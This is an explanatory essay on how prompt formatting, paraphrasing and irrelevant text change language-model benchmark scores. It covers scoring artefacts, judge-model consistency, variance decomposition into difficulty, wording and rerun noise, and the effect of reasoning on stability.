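A model whose accuracy varies little across formats on short questions can still vary more on harder tasks. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a long document of invented facts and asked questions about it. The same facts appeared as plain lines, formatted lists, tables or continuous prose. Up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the models answered nearly everything correctly in every layout. Beyond that, accuracy fell and depended more on layout, with one model scoring 48 points higher on its best layout than on its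 worst at 128,000 tokens. The best layout for one model at one length could be the worst for another. Part of the gap may come from wording, because turning a list into prose changes the sentences as well as the punctuation. The pattern still makes sense, since near-ties between answers are rarer on easy questions.

Recent models can also do badly with one particular template. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% on all five. With a simpler prompt without examples, GPT-5.4 reached 93% on one task. Removing the examples is a bigger change than a new separator, so this gap is not a spread in the FormatSpread sense. But the standard prompt badly understated how well GPT-5.4 could do that task.

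### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what the format is. Su and colleagues added one line naming the character that separated the examples. This raised the average score across characters in all nine combinations of model and test, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. But by their own scores, the spread across characters narrowed in five combinations and widened in four. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, the average rose from 30% to 58% while the spread grew from 29 points to 46, because the extra line helped far more with some characters than with others.

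Seleznyov and colleagues compared several other remedies on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 tasks and ten formats. They counted a remedy as successful on a model if it reduced the average spread by a statistically significant amount.

**Batch Calibration** did best, with successes on six of the eight models, and it also raised average accuracy on all eight. It assumes that a format can push a model towards one answer whatever the item says. To correct for this, the software runs a batch of B items in the same format, averages the log probability of each possible answer, and subtracts that average before it picks a winner:

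$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_i) \right]$$

Suppose a model typically gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% in some format. If it gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40% on one item, "no" is more likely than usual for that format. The corrected scores are log(0.6/0.7) = −0.15 for "yes" and log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 for "no", so the answer changes to "no".

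Batch Calibration may wrongly correct a model that favours "yes" because "yes" is usually right. When Seleznyov and colleagues rebuilt the tasks so that 90% of items had the same correct answer, its performance fell more than that of any other remedy. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers and access to their probabilities, so it cannot be used for essays or with many commercial models.

Template Ensembles average the probabilities for each item over several formats, five in this study. This reduced spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one very bad format could lower the average. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding, which penalises answers whose probability changes when random tokens replace some of the prompt, ranked worst of all the methods for correctness, on average. Seleznyov and colleagues also fine-tuned models on varied formats, which raised accuracy sharply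 but reduced spread on only one model and increased it on another.

For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, a majority vote replaced the average, because a vote needs only the answers and not their probabilities. The average spread fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. A vote is less affected than an average by one bad format, since that format counts only once however confident the model is. Voting requires several model calls for every answer, and it doesn't make the model itself less sensitive to format, so a user who sends a single prompt still gets whatever that format produces.

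*Beyond Magic Words* (2026) describes another option, a search that favours prompts whose close paraphrases also score well, rather than the highest-scoring prompt. This could suit a company that reuses one prompt many times, but it would not help people who type their own.

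## Whether the model or the scoring is unstable

A spread in scores across templates can come from the model's answers or from the way a program grades them. Hua and colleagues argue that the grading is mostly to blame:

1. Rigid scoring marks some correct answers wrong.
2. How often it does so depends on the template.
3. If a judge model grades answers by their meaning instead, most of the variation between templates disappears.
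4. Most of the variation was therefore in the scoring and not in the model.

### The experiment behind the argument

Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. In the other three, the models write answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), competition mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). They used 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates vary the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

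The usual scoring depended on the benchmark. For multiple choice, software compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, it counted shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the right answer is "50 years". For MATH, it simplified the final expression and checked whether it equalled the right one. SimpleQA has no rule-based scorer. The judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the right answer and the model's reply, and classified the two answers as matching or not.

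On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ran from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A standard deviation of 28 points is close to the largest possible for that range, so most templates must have scored near 90% or near 25%, which is what guessing would get. This looks more like a scoring method that fails under some templates than a model that gets slightly worse. For example, one template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural next token after the prompt is "I". Comparing the probabilities of four letters at that point reveals little about which option the model would choose.

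Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under different templates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. With only four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Judge model |
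|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and 3 commercial models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result fits the argument well, because the benchmark's rule-based scorer already accepts equivalent expressions, so a judge had little to correct. GPQA Diamond fits less well, because the order of the four open models still changed often under the judge. The correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, but the usual scoring was never applied to those models, so its correlation of 0.15 should be compared with 0.50.

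The effect also appears in an older model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the family that Sclar and colleagues tested with FormatSpread, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when a judge scored the answers.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, the comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored. The usual scoring uses probabilities taken before the model has written anything, while the judge scores a finished reply. The probabilities do come from the model and change with the template, but they are a poor guide to what a user would see. Still, the experiment cannot show that rigid scoring rejected correct answers on these tests, because that scoring was not applied to written answers.

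### Grading the same replies twice

A cleaner test grades the same replies in two ways. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) with five small open models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model ARC-Challenge questions in five versions of the prompt, one of which asked the model to reason before answering. Their scoring program read only the first character of each reply, so a reply that opened with "Let" counted as the answer "L".

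Average accuracy was 14% with the reasoning prompt and 80% with the other four. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B", accuracy with the reasoning prompt rose to 76%. All five models had initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a warning sign that a scorer is misreading replies.

Other mismatches are harder to foresee. *AlgoPilot* (2026) compares a direct prompt with one that invites the model to think about which algorithm to use. The second prompt led some models to wrap their replies in a Python code block, where the scoring program picked up a placeholder such as "{difference}" instead of the computed number. This error made the second prompt appear to lower accuracy. Among replies without a code block, accuracy was about the same for both prompts, at 84% to 87%.

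These errors also affect some models much more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared a pattern-matching scorer with a judge model on 36 open models and 15 tests. Human raters agreed with the judge on 97.5% of a sample. The pattern-matching scorer understated Llama-3-70B's accuracy in mathematics by 30 points, almost entirely because it could not find an answer in the required form. It understated Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on questions about a passage by 29 points because it found correct answers but marked them wrong. On multiple-choice tests, it dropped Qwen-3-32B about 18 places in the ranking. These results show how a template that changes the style of replies could reorder models without changing what they know, although the study did not vary the template.

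After Karmakar and Chatterjee set the reasoning prompt aside, the spread on ARC-Challenge still ranged from 5 to 57 points across ten models. It is hard to say how much of this is real, because the first-character rule produced these scores too. The spread was widest for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which is trained to reason before it answers, and the rule is most likely to misread that kind of reply.

### How much unreadable answers explain

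Mehta's comparison of five answer formats, which covers 140,000 replies to questions from seven tests, also shows how closely accuracy follows the share of replies from which a program can extract an answer. Mehta calls the spread in accuracy across formats the Format Sensitivity Index. The Parseability Sensitivity Index is the spread in the share of replies with an extractable answer. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven tests.

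| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |

Phi-4 did worst when the prompt asked for a JSON object and forbade markdown, a notation for formatting text. It opened 85% of its replies with a markdown code fence, a line of punctuation that marks the start of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies in this format, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

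Across all 140 combinations of model, test and format, the correlation between readability and accuracy was 0.825. A regression that allowed for differences between models, tests and formats gave a slope of 0.82, so accuracy rose by about 8 points for every 10-point rise in readability. Part of this link is true by definition, because Mehta counts every unreadable reply as wrong. If P is the share of replies that are readable and C is the share of readable replies that are correct, then

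$$\text{accuracy} = P \times C$$

If C stays at 80%, accuracy must rise by 8 points whenever P rises by 10. The regression is still informative, because it would have fitted badly if the formats had changed C a lot. In this experiment, the format affected whether the program could read an answer much more than whether a readable answer was right.

Mehta's test setup caused some of the unreadable replies. It capped replies at 24 tokens, but one format asked for reasoning followed by an answer, which hardly fits within that limit.

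### Whether a format failure is the model's failure

Hua and colleagues treat a correct answer in the wrong form as the scorer's mistake. But it can also be the model's mistake, as when Phi-4 used markdown after the prompt told it not to. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) marks an answer wrong if a program cannot extract it, on the grounds that such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

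The failure causes problems when software reads the output. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model with 7 billion parameters played several roles in turn, passing its work from one to the next as JSON. Between 30% and 40% of the JSON was malformed, and the software passed the broken text to the next role, which no longer had the original question. When the same model wrote ordinary prose, the output was almost always usable.

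Whether a failure of format should count depends on what the test is for. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say that keeping to a format is an important ability but should not distort a score for knowledge or mathematics, which seems right. A mathematics test should accept a correct answer in any clear form, while a company choosing a model for an automated system should test it with the program that will read its output. Even then, the program should handle formatting problems that are easy to fix. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out that common practice cannot distinguish a valid JSON object inside a code fence from a reply with no JSON at all, though the fence is easy to strip off.

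Many newer models rarely produce unreadable output. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 19 of 21 models produced invalid JSON less than 2% of the time on text inputs, and six never did. GPT-OSS 20B was an exception, at 13.2%. But even models that kept to the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

Asking for a format can also make the answer itself worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with either a short request to think step by step or a detailed JSON form to fill in. The scoring program could read every completed reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with JSON, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%.

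Haiku's loss came largely from replies that hit the length limit, which a tester can raise, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained after Fan quadrupled the limit. A prompt that asked for the same details in ordinary prose lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 9 points, so the extra instructions explain only part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini recovered most of the lost accuracy when it reasoned freely first and converted its solution to JSON afterwards. A better scorer could not have recovered that accuracy, because the model's answers had been wrong. However, asking a model to fill in a detailed form changes the prompt much more than a new separator does, and arguably sets a different task.

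### Whether judge models are steady

A judge is also a language model, so replacing a rigid scorer with one could move the sensitivity to the judge. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judge models and 880 items. Each judge received every item under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also received the identical prompt a second time, which gave a noise floor.

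Rewording lowered agreement below that floor on all four of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks. The average loss was 18 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 points when they chose between two passages or responses. Much of the loss on coherence came from the fine scale, as it shrank to 7 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low. The researchers did not have people check that each pair of instructions meant the same thing, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the remaining effect.

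Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that switching to an equivalent judging prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. This is weaker evidence because the study covers only ten questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared responses of similar quality. Even with an unchanged prompt, about 14% of individual verdicts went against the majority, so noise may have caused some of the changes.

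Testers often set a judge's temperature to 0 to make its grades repeatable, but this can make the wording matter more. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0. The chance that two runs of the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while the variation due to wording rose nearly fivefold. Suppose a judge prefers response A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. At temperature 1, its verdicts are close to random under both wordings. At temperature 0, it always picks A under the first and B under the second, so repeating either prompt would give the same verdict every time and hide the effect of wording.

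Changing what the judging instruction means can do far more damage than rewording it. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had models grade a university exam and found that a short preamble telling them to be strict made 14 of 17 open models too inaccurate to use. The harm came from two sentences about withholding credit, including "never give partial credit", rather than from the stern tone. The result shows that a grade from a judge model means little unless the reader knows the judge's prompt.

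These findings weaken Hua and colleagues' argument less than they might seem to, partly because Hua and colleagues gave their judge the right answer, while Bellibatlu and colleagues did not. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that giving DeepSeek-V3 the right answers to mathematics problems raised its agreement with the true grades from 0.72 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the right answers. Different judges also tend to agree on short factual answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

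Hua and colleagues also kept the judge's prompt fixed within each benchmark while they varied the template for the model being tested. A harsher judging prompt would probably have lowered all 12 scores together, changing the average more than the spread. They tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge. For six of the seven models, the standard deviation across templates changed by at most 0.2 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been grading its own answers, it fell from 2.0 points to 0.5, so most of that model's small apparent sensitivity came from the judge.

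### What remains when people grade the answers

The best check on the artefact argument comes from Hua and colleagues' own data. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. The students' majority grades agreed closely with the judge's, except on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more among themselves. The judge therefore missed few differences that a person would have noticed.

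For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 86% on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but on the other 27% of questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. People graded the answers, so rigid scoring cannot explain these differences.

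The 27% figure is the share of questions with mixed results, not the share of answers that changed. In each of those questions, between one and six of the 12 answers differ from the majority, which amounts to between about 2% and 14% of all answers. Some of these differences have causes other than wording. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, and Hua and colleagues do not report rerunning identical prompts. Greedy decoding should have kept variation between identical runs low, but it does not guarantee identical replies.

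The claim that prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring holds for large swings in average scores, but not for individual answers. When a study reports a spread of tens of points, uses rigid scoring and does not say how many replies were readable, the scoring is the first thing to suspect. But Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge barely changed across templates when scored by the judge, while human graders found that its correctness varied with the template on 14% of the questions they graded. Both can be true if a change of template gains the model about as many correct answers as it loses.

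## Steady averages and unsteady answers

Spread compares only averages, so it misses gains and losses of right answers that cancel out. To detect them, a tester has to measure how much the outcome on each item varies when only the wording changes.

### Splitting the variance in correctness

Suppose a tester gives a model four items, each in four wordings, and records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

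| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Item's average | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Item 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

The model scores 50% with every wording, so the spread in scores is zero. Yet if the tester switches from wording C to wording D, the model's answer to item 2 changes from right to wrong and its answer to item 3 changes from wrong to right.

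Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, picks this up. If Y is the result on item i in wording j, the law of total variance splits the variance of all 16 results into a part between items and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{Y}_i) + \operatorname{E}_i[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})]$$

The difficulty variance is the variance between the item averages. The four averages lie 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 away from the overall mean of 0.5, and the mean of these squared distances is 0.15625. The wording variance is the average variance within items. Items 1 and 4 never change, while items 2 and 3 each have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the average over the four items is 0.09375. The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.25. The brittleness share is the wording variance divided by the total, or 0.09375 / 0.25 = 37.5%.

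The chance that two wordings, picked independently at random, produce different results on a randomly chosen item is twice the wording variance, or 18.75% in the table. This chance can't be calculated from the brittleness share alone, because the share is a fraction of the total variance, which depends on accuracy. With a brittleness share of 50%, two random wordings would disagree on 25% of items for a model with 50% accuracy, but on about 5% for a model with 95% accuracy.

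A change in wording can make every item harder, which lowers the average score, or it can help on some items and hurt on others. All of the wording variance in the table is of the second kind. Such effects mostly cancel in a long test. With 1,000 items, they add only about a thousandth of their variance to the variance of the score, whereas a shift that affects every item does not shrink as items are added.

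Two studies report very different effects of wording because they measure different kinds of variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute to wording roughly half of the variance in whether individual results are correct, for most of the open-weight models they tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes to wording only 2.7% of the variance in the average score on MMLU. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four wordings, but a range that small is compatible with many more flips on individual questions.

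### Separating wording from rerun noise

The table treats each result as fixed, but a model may answer differently when it receives the identical prompt again. Let p be the probability that the model answers item i correctly in wording j. Applying the law of total variance once more, within each wording, gives three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{p}_i)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_i[\operatorname{Var}_j(p_{ij})]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_{ij}[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})]}_{\text{rerun noise}}$$

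The rerun term has this form because a result that is 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0, has variance p(1 − p). To estimate it, a tester has to run each item several times in each wording, because a single run cannot separate noise from the effect of wording. If the model had a 75% chance of getting item 2 right in every wording, the wording would have no effect, but four single runs would still contain exactly one wrong answer 42% of the time.

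Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their wording variance as an upper bound. They set Claude Opus 4.5's temperature to 0, which should have kept its rerun noise low.

Rerun noise can be large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models repeatedly on a programming benchmark and found that differences between tasks explained 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model. Rerun noise made up the other 5% to 41%. A study with one run per wording would count all of that noise as brittleness. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the output was and rerun noise 11%. For fluency, another standard measure of creativity, prompts explained 4% and rerun noise 34%.

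*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made a similar split for reruns, without varying the wording. When two models answered the same questions, rerun noise usually added more uncertainty to the gap between them than the choice of questions did. Comparing two wordings of a prompt also uses the same questions, so rerun noise is likely to matter there too.

### Brittlebench

Brittlebench, a test suite by Romanou and colleagues from Meta and the Swiss university EPFL, applies 14 perturbations to existing benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points, for two commercial models. A negative number means accuracy rose.

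| Kind of perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words and spacing (6) | 3.22 | 5.53 |
| Added persona or emotional phrase (2) | 0.77 | 4.04 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt (3) | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrases (3) | 0.13 | 5.01 |
| All 14 | 1.48 | 4.02 |

Some perturbations lowered scores much more than the averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when the researchers put extra spaces between words, and GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typing errors. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points but barely changed Claude's. Faulty paraphrases would probably have lowered both scores, so most of this loss seems to come from GPT-5 itself, at least with so little reasoning.

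Among open-weight models, padding often caused the largest losses. Line breaks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 10.7 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but they barely affected GPT-5 and slightly helped Claude. Scoring may explain part of this difference. Combining perturbations can also do far more harm than using one alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 45%.

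A single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any change in their order, however small. When prompts had no worked examples, three of the six had average accuracies between 46.9% and 48.7%, so a slight shift could easily reorder them. The perturbed order's rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives a correlation of 0.94, so the extra spaces typically changed the order by about one such swap and the line breaks by more.

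Romanou and colleagues calculate each model's brittleness share by dividing its wording variance, summed over all the tests, by its total variance. The share is about half for most open-weight models, large and small, and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones. Since the commercial models also have less total variance, their answers flip less often than you would expect from the shares alone.

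The share also varies by test. It exceeds half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty accounts for most of the variance on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, leaving sensitivity to wording as the main difference between them. On GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, because the test is very hard for open-weight models. If a model guessed at random on every question, no item would be easier than another, so almost all of its variance would fall within items and it would look extremely brittle. A high share can therefore result from guessing as well as from unsteadiness on questions the model can answer.

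### Paraphrases that barely move the score

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions that call for a written answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with those checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the test. The researchers used deterministic decoding to limit variation between reruns.

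For each question, Faghih and colleagues compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B was 16.9% accurate either way, but the two results differed on 23% of questions. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 0.1 points, but the two results differed on 14% of questions.

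These percentages overstate how often a model switches between right and wrong. Both factual tests grade results as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another counts as inconsistent. Llama-3-8B's results differed on 15.7% of SimpleQA questions. But it got only 3.5% right in the original wording and 2.9% when scored by the most common result, so at most 6.4% of questions can have changed between correct and anything else. On the rest of the questions where its results differed, it must have switched between answering wrongly and not attempting the question.

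The pattern is clearer in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, GPT-4.1 got 94% right in the original wording, but its results varied across wordings on 15% of the questions. Some of this variation may come from faulty paraphrases. All 13 models, weak and strong, lost accuracy on the paraphrased GSM8K questions, by between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. Such a uniform loss could come from a small number of questions damaged by paraphrasing, or from models having memorised the originals.

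Faghih and colleagues argue that when a model answers a question correctly in at least one wording, it has stored the answer but cannot always retrieve it. This is more convincing when the answer is an obscure date than when there are only two or three plausible answers, because a model may then guess correctly in one of several tries. They also had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, which raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. But much of this gain came with models answering more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%.

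### Irrelevant text before a question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless made-up words of three to eight random letters before each question and left the question itself unchanged. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. They turned reasoning off or, where they couldn't, used the lowest setting.

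Zhang and colleagues measure changes in the probability of a right answer, which captures more than a single flip does. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text, and twice after each of ten different texts. If s is the probability of a right answer to question i, with j = 0 for no added text and M for the number of texts, the average change on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

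**Instability** is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

**Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Suppose out of every ten questions, one becomes 40 percentage points more likely to be answered correctly, one becomes 40 points less likely, and eight stay the same. Average accuracy does not change, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40. Both measures first average each question's change over the ten texts, so they miss questions where some texts help and others hurt by the same amount.

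Both measures would come out above zero even if the added text had no effect. They ignore the sign of each difference, so random differences can't cancel out. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the noise floor, the value each measure would have from chance alone. In each of 1,000 trials, they draw groups at random from the answers given without added text, one to stand for the baseline and ten to stand for the ten added texts, and calculate the measures from these groups. They then subtract the average result from the measured value. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's measured instability was 4.6 points and its noise floor was 2.2, so nearly half of the apparent effect was noise.

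The table compares GPT-5.5 with Mistral-Large-3 after this correction, with 10,000 tokens of added text. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
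| GPQA | GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| | Mistral-Large-3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral-Large-3's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell by less than 2 points, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions the chance of a right answer fell by about 52 points. The smaller drops on Humanity's Last Exam are partly a floor effect, since the chance of a right answer can't fall far when it is already low.

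Picking out the worst-affected questions can overstate the loss, because some of them look bad only by chance. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used half of the runs to pick the questions and the other half to measure the loss. On MMLU-Pro, this gave worst-tail degradation of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 for Mistral-Large-3, slightly higher than the bootstrap-corrected figures. The large gap between the models therefore doesn't depend on one method of removing noise.

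Meaningless text also raised the average accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA by 8.5 points, with an instability of 13.6, the highest in the study.

The affected questions differed almost completely from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00 across all pairs. Rerun noise does not explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs into random halves, the changes in the two halves had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model. A model's sensitive questions are therefore fairly stable, but a tester cannot find them by testing a different model.

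The questions' ambiguity, as rated by three judge models, also did not predict which answers would change. A model's uncertainty without the added text was a better predictor. Answers to questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.21. This fits the idea that a small change can easily shift a model's answer when it is almost evenly split between options, but uncertainty did not predict whether the text would help or hurt.

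### Ten tokens and ten thousand

Ten thousand tokens of made-up words come to about 21,000 characters, which is too long to count as a slight alteration. Zhang and colleagues also tested shorter texts on MMLU-Pro. Just ten tokens, or about three made-up words, caused noticeable instability and worst-tail degradation. GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation had roughly levelled off by 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept rising up to 10,000 tokens.

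The long irrelevant texts also affected different questions from the short ones, rather than just having a stronger effect on the same questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. The 10,000-token results matter for systems that feed a model long documents or logs, but the 10-token and 100-token results are better evidence about small changes to a prompt.

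### What reasoning changes

Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before it answered greatly reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro, and closed most of its gap with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's accuracy without added text rose from 81% to 88%. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high, however, did not lower worst-tail degradation for either model.

GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, but prompting it to think step by step had a similar effect. Its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, worst-tail degradation fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because thinking longer helps less when the model cannot recall a fact than when it has to calculate something.

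The types of error are consistent with this. When GPT-5.4 answered MMLU-Pro questions without reasoning, 62% of the errors introduced by the added text were calculation mistakes. With high reasoning effort, these mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning helped much less when the question itself was altered. Typing errors, deleted stop words or extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned first. A judge model also rated its reasoning lower on the altered questions. These results suggest that reasoning helps less with changes that damage the question than with irrelevant text placed before it, which leaves the question intact.

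### Whether steadiness comes with competence

If near-ties cause most flips, a model should become steadier as it masters a task. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that this largely happens, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring steadiness separately.

They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, including IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and GPQA. Each model answered 100 items from each dataset under 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. An item counted as steady only if the model gave the same answer all 24 times. In a linear regression, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in steadiness, and steadiness rose by slightly more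 than one point for each point of accuracy.

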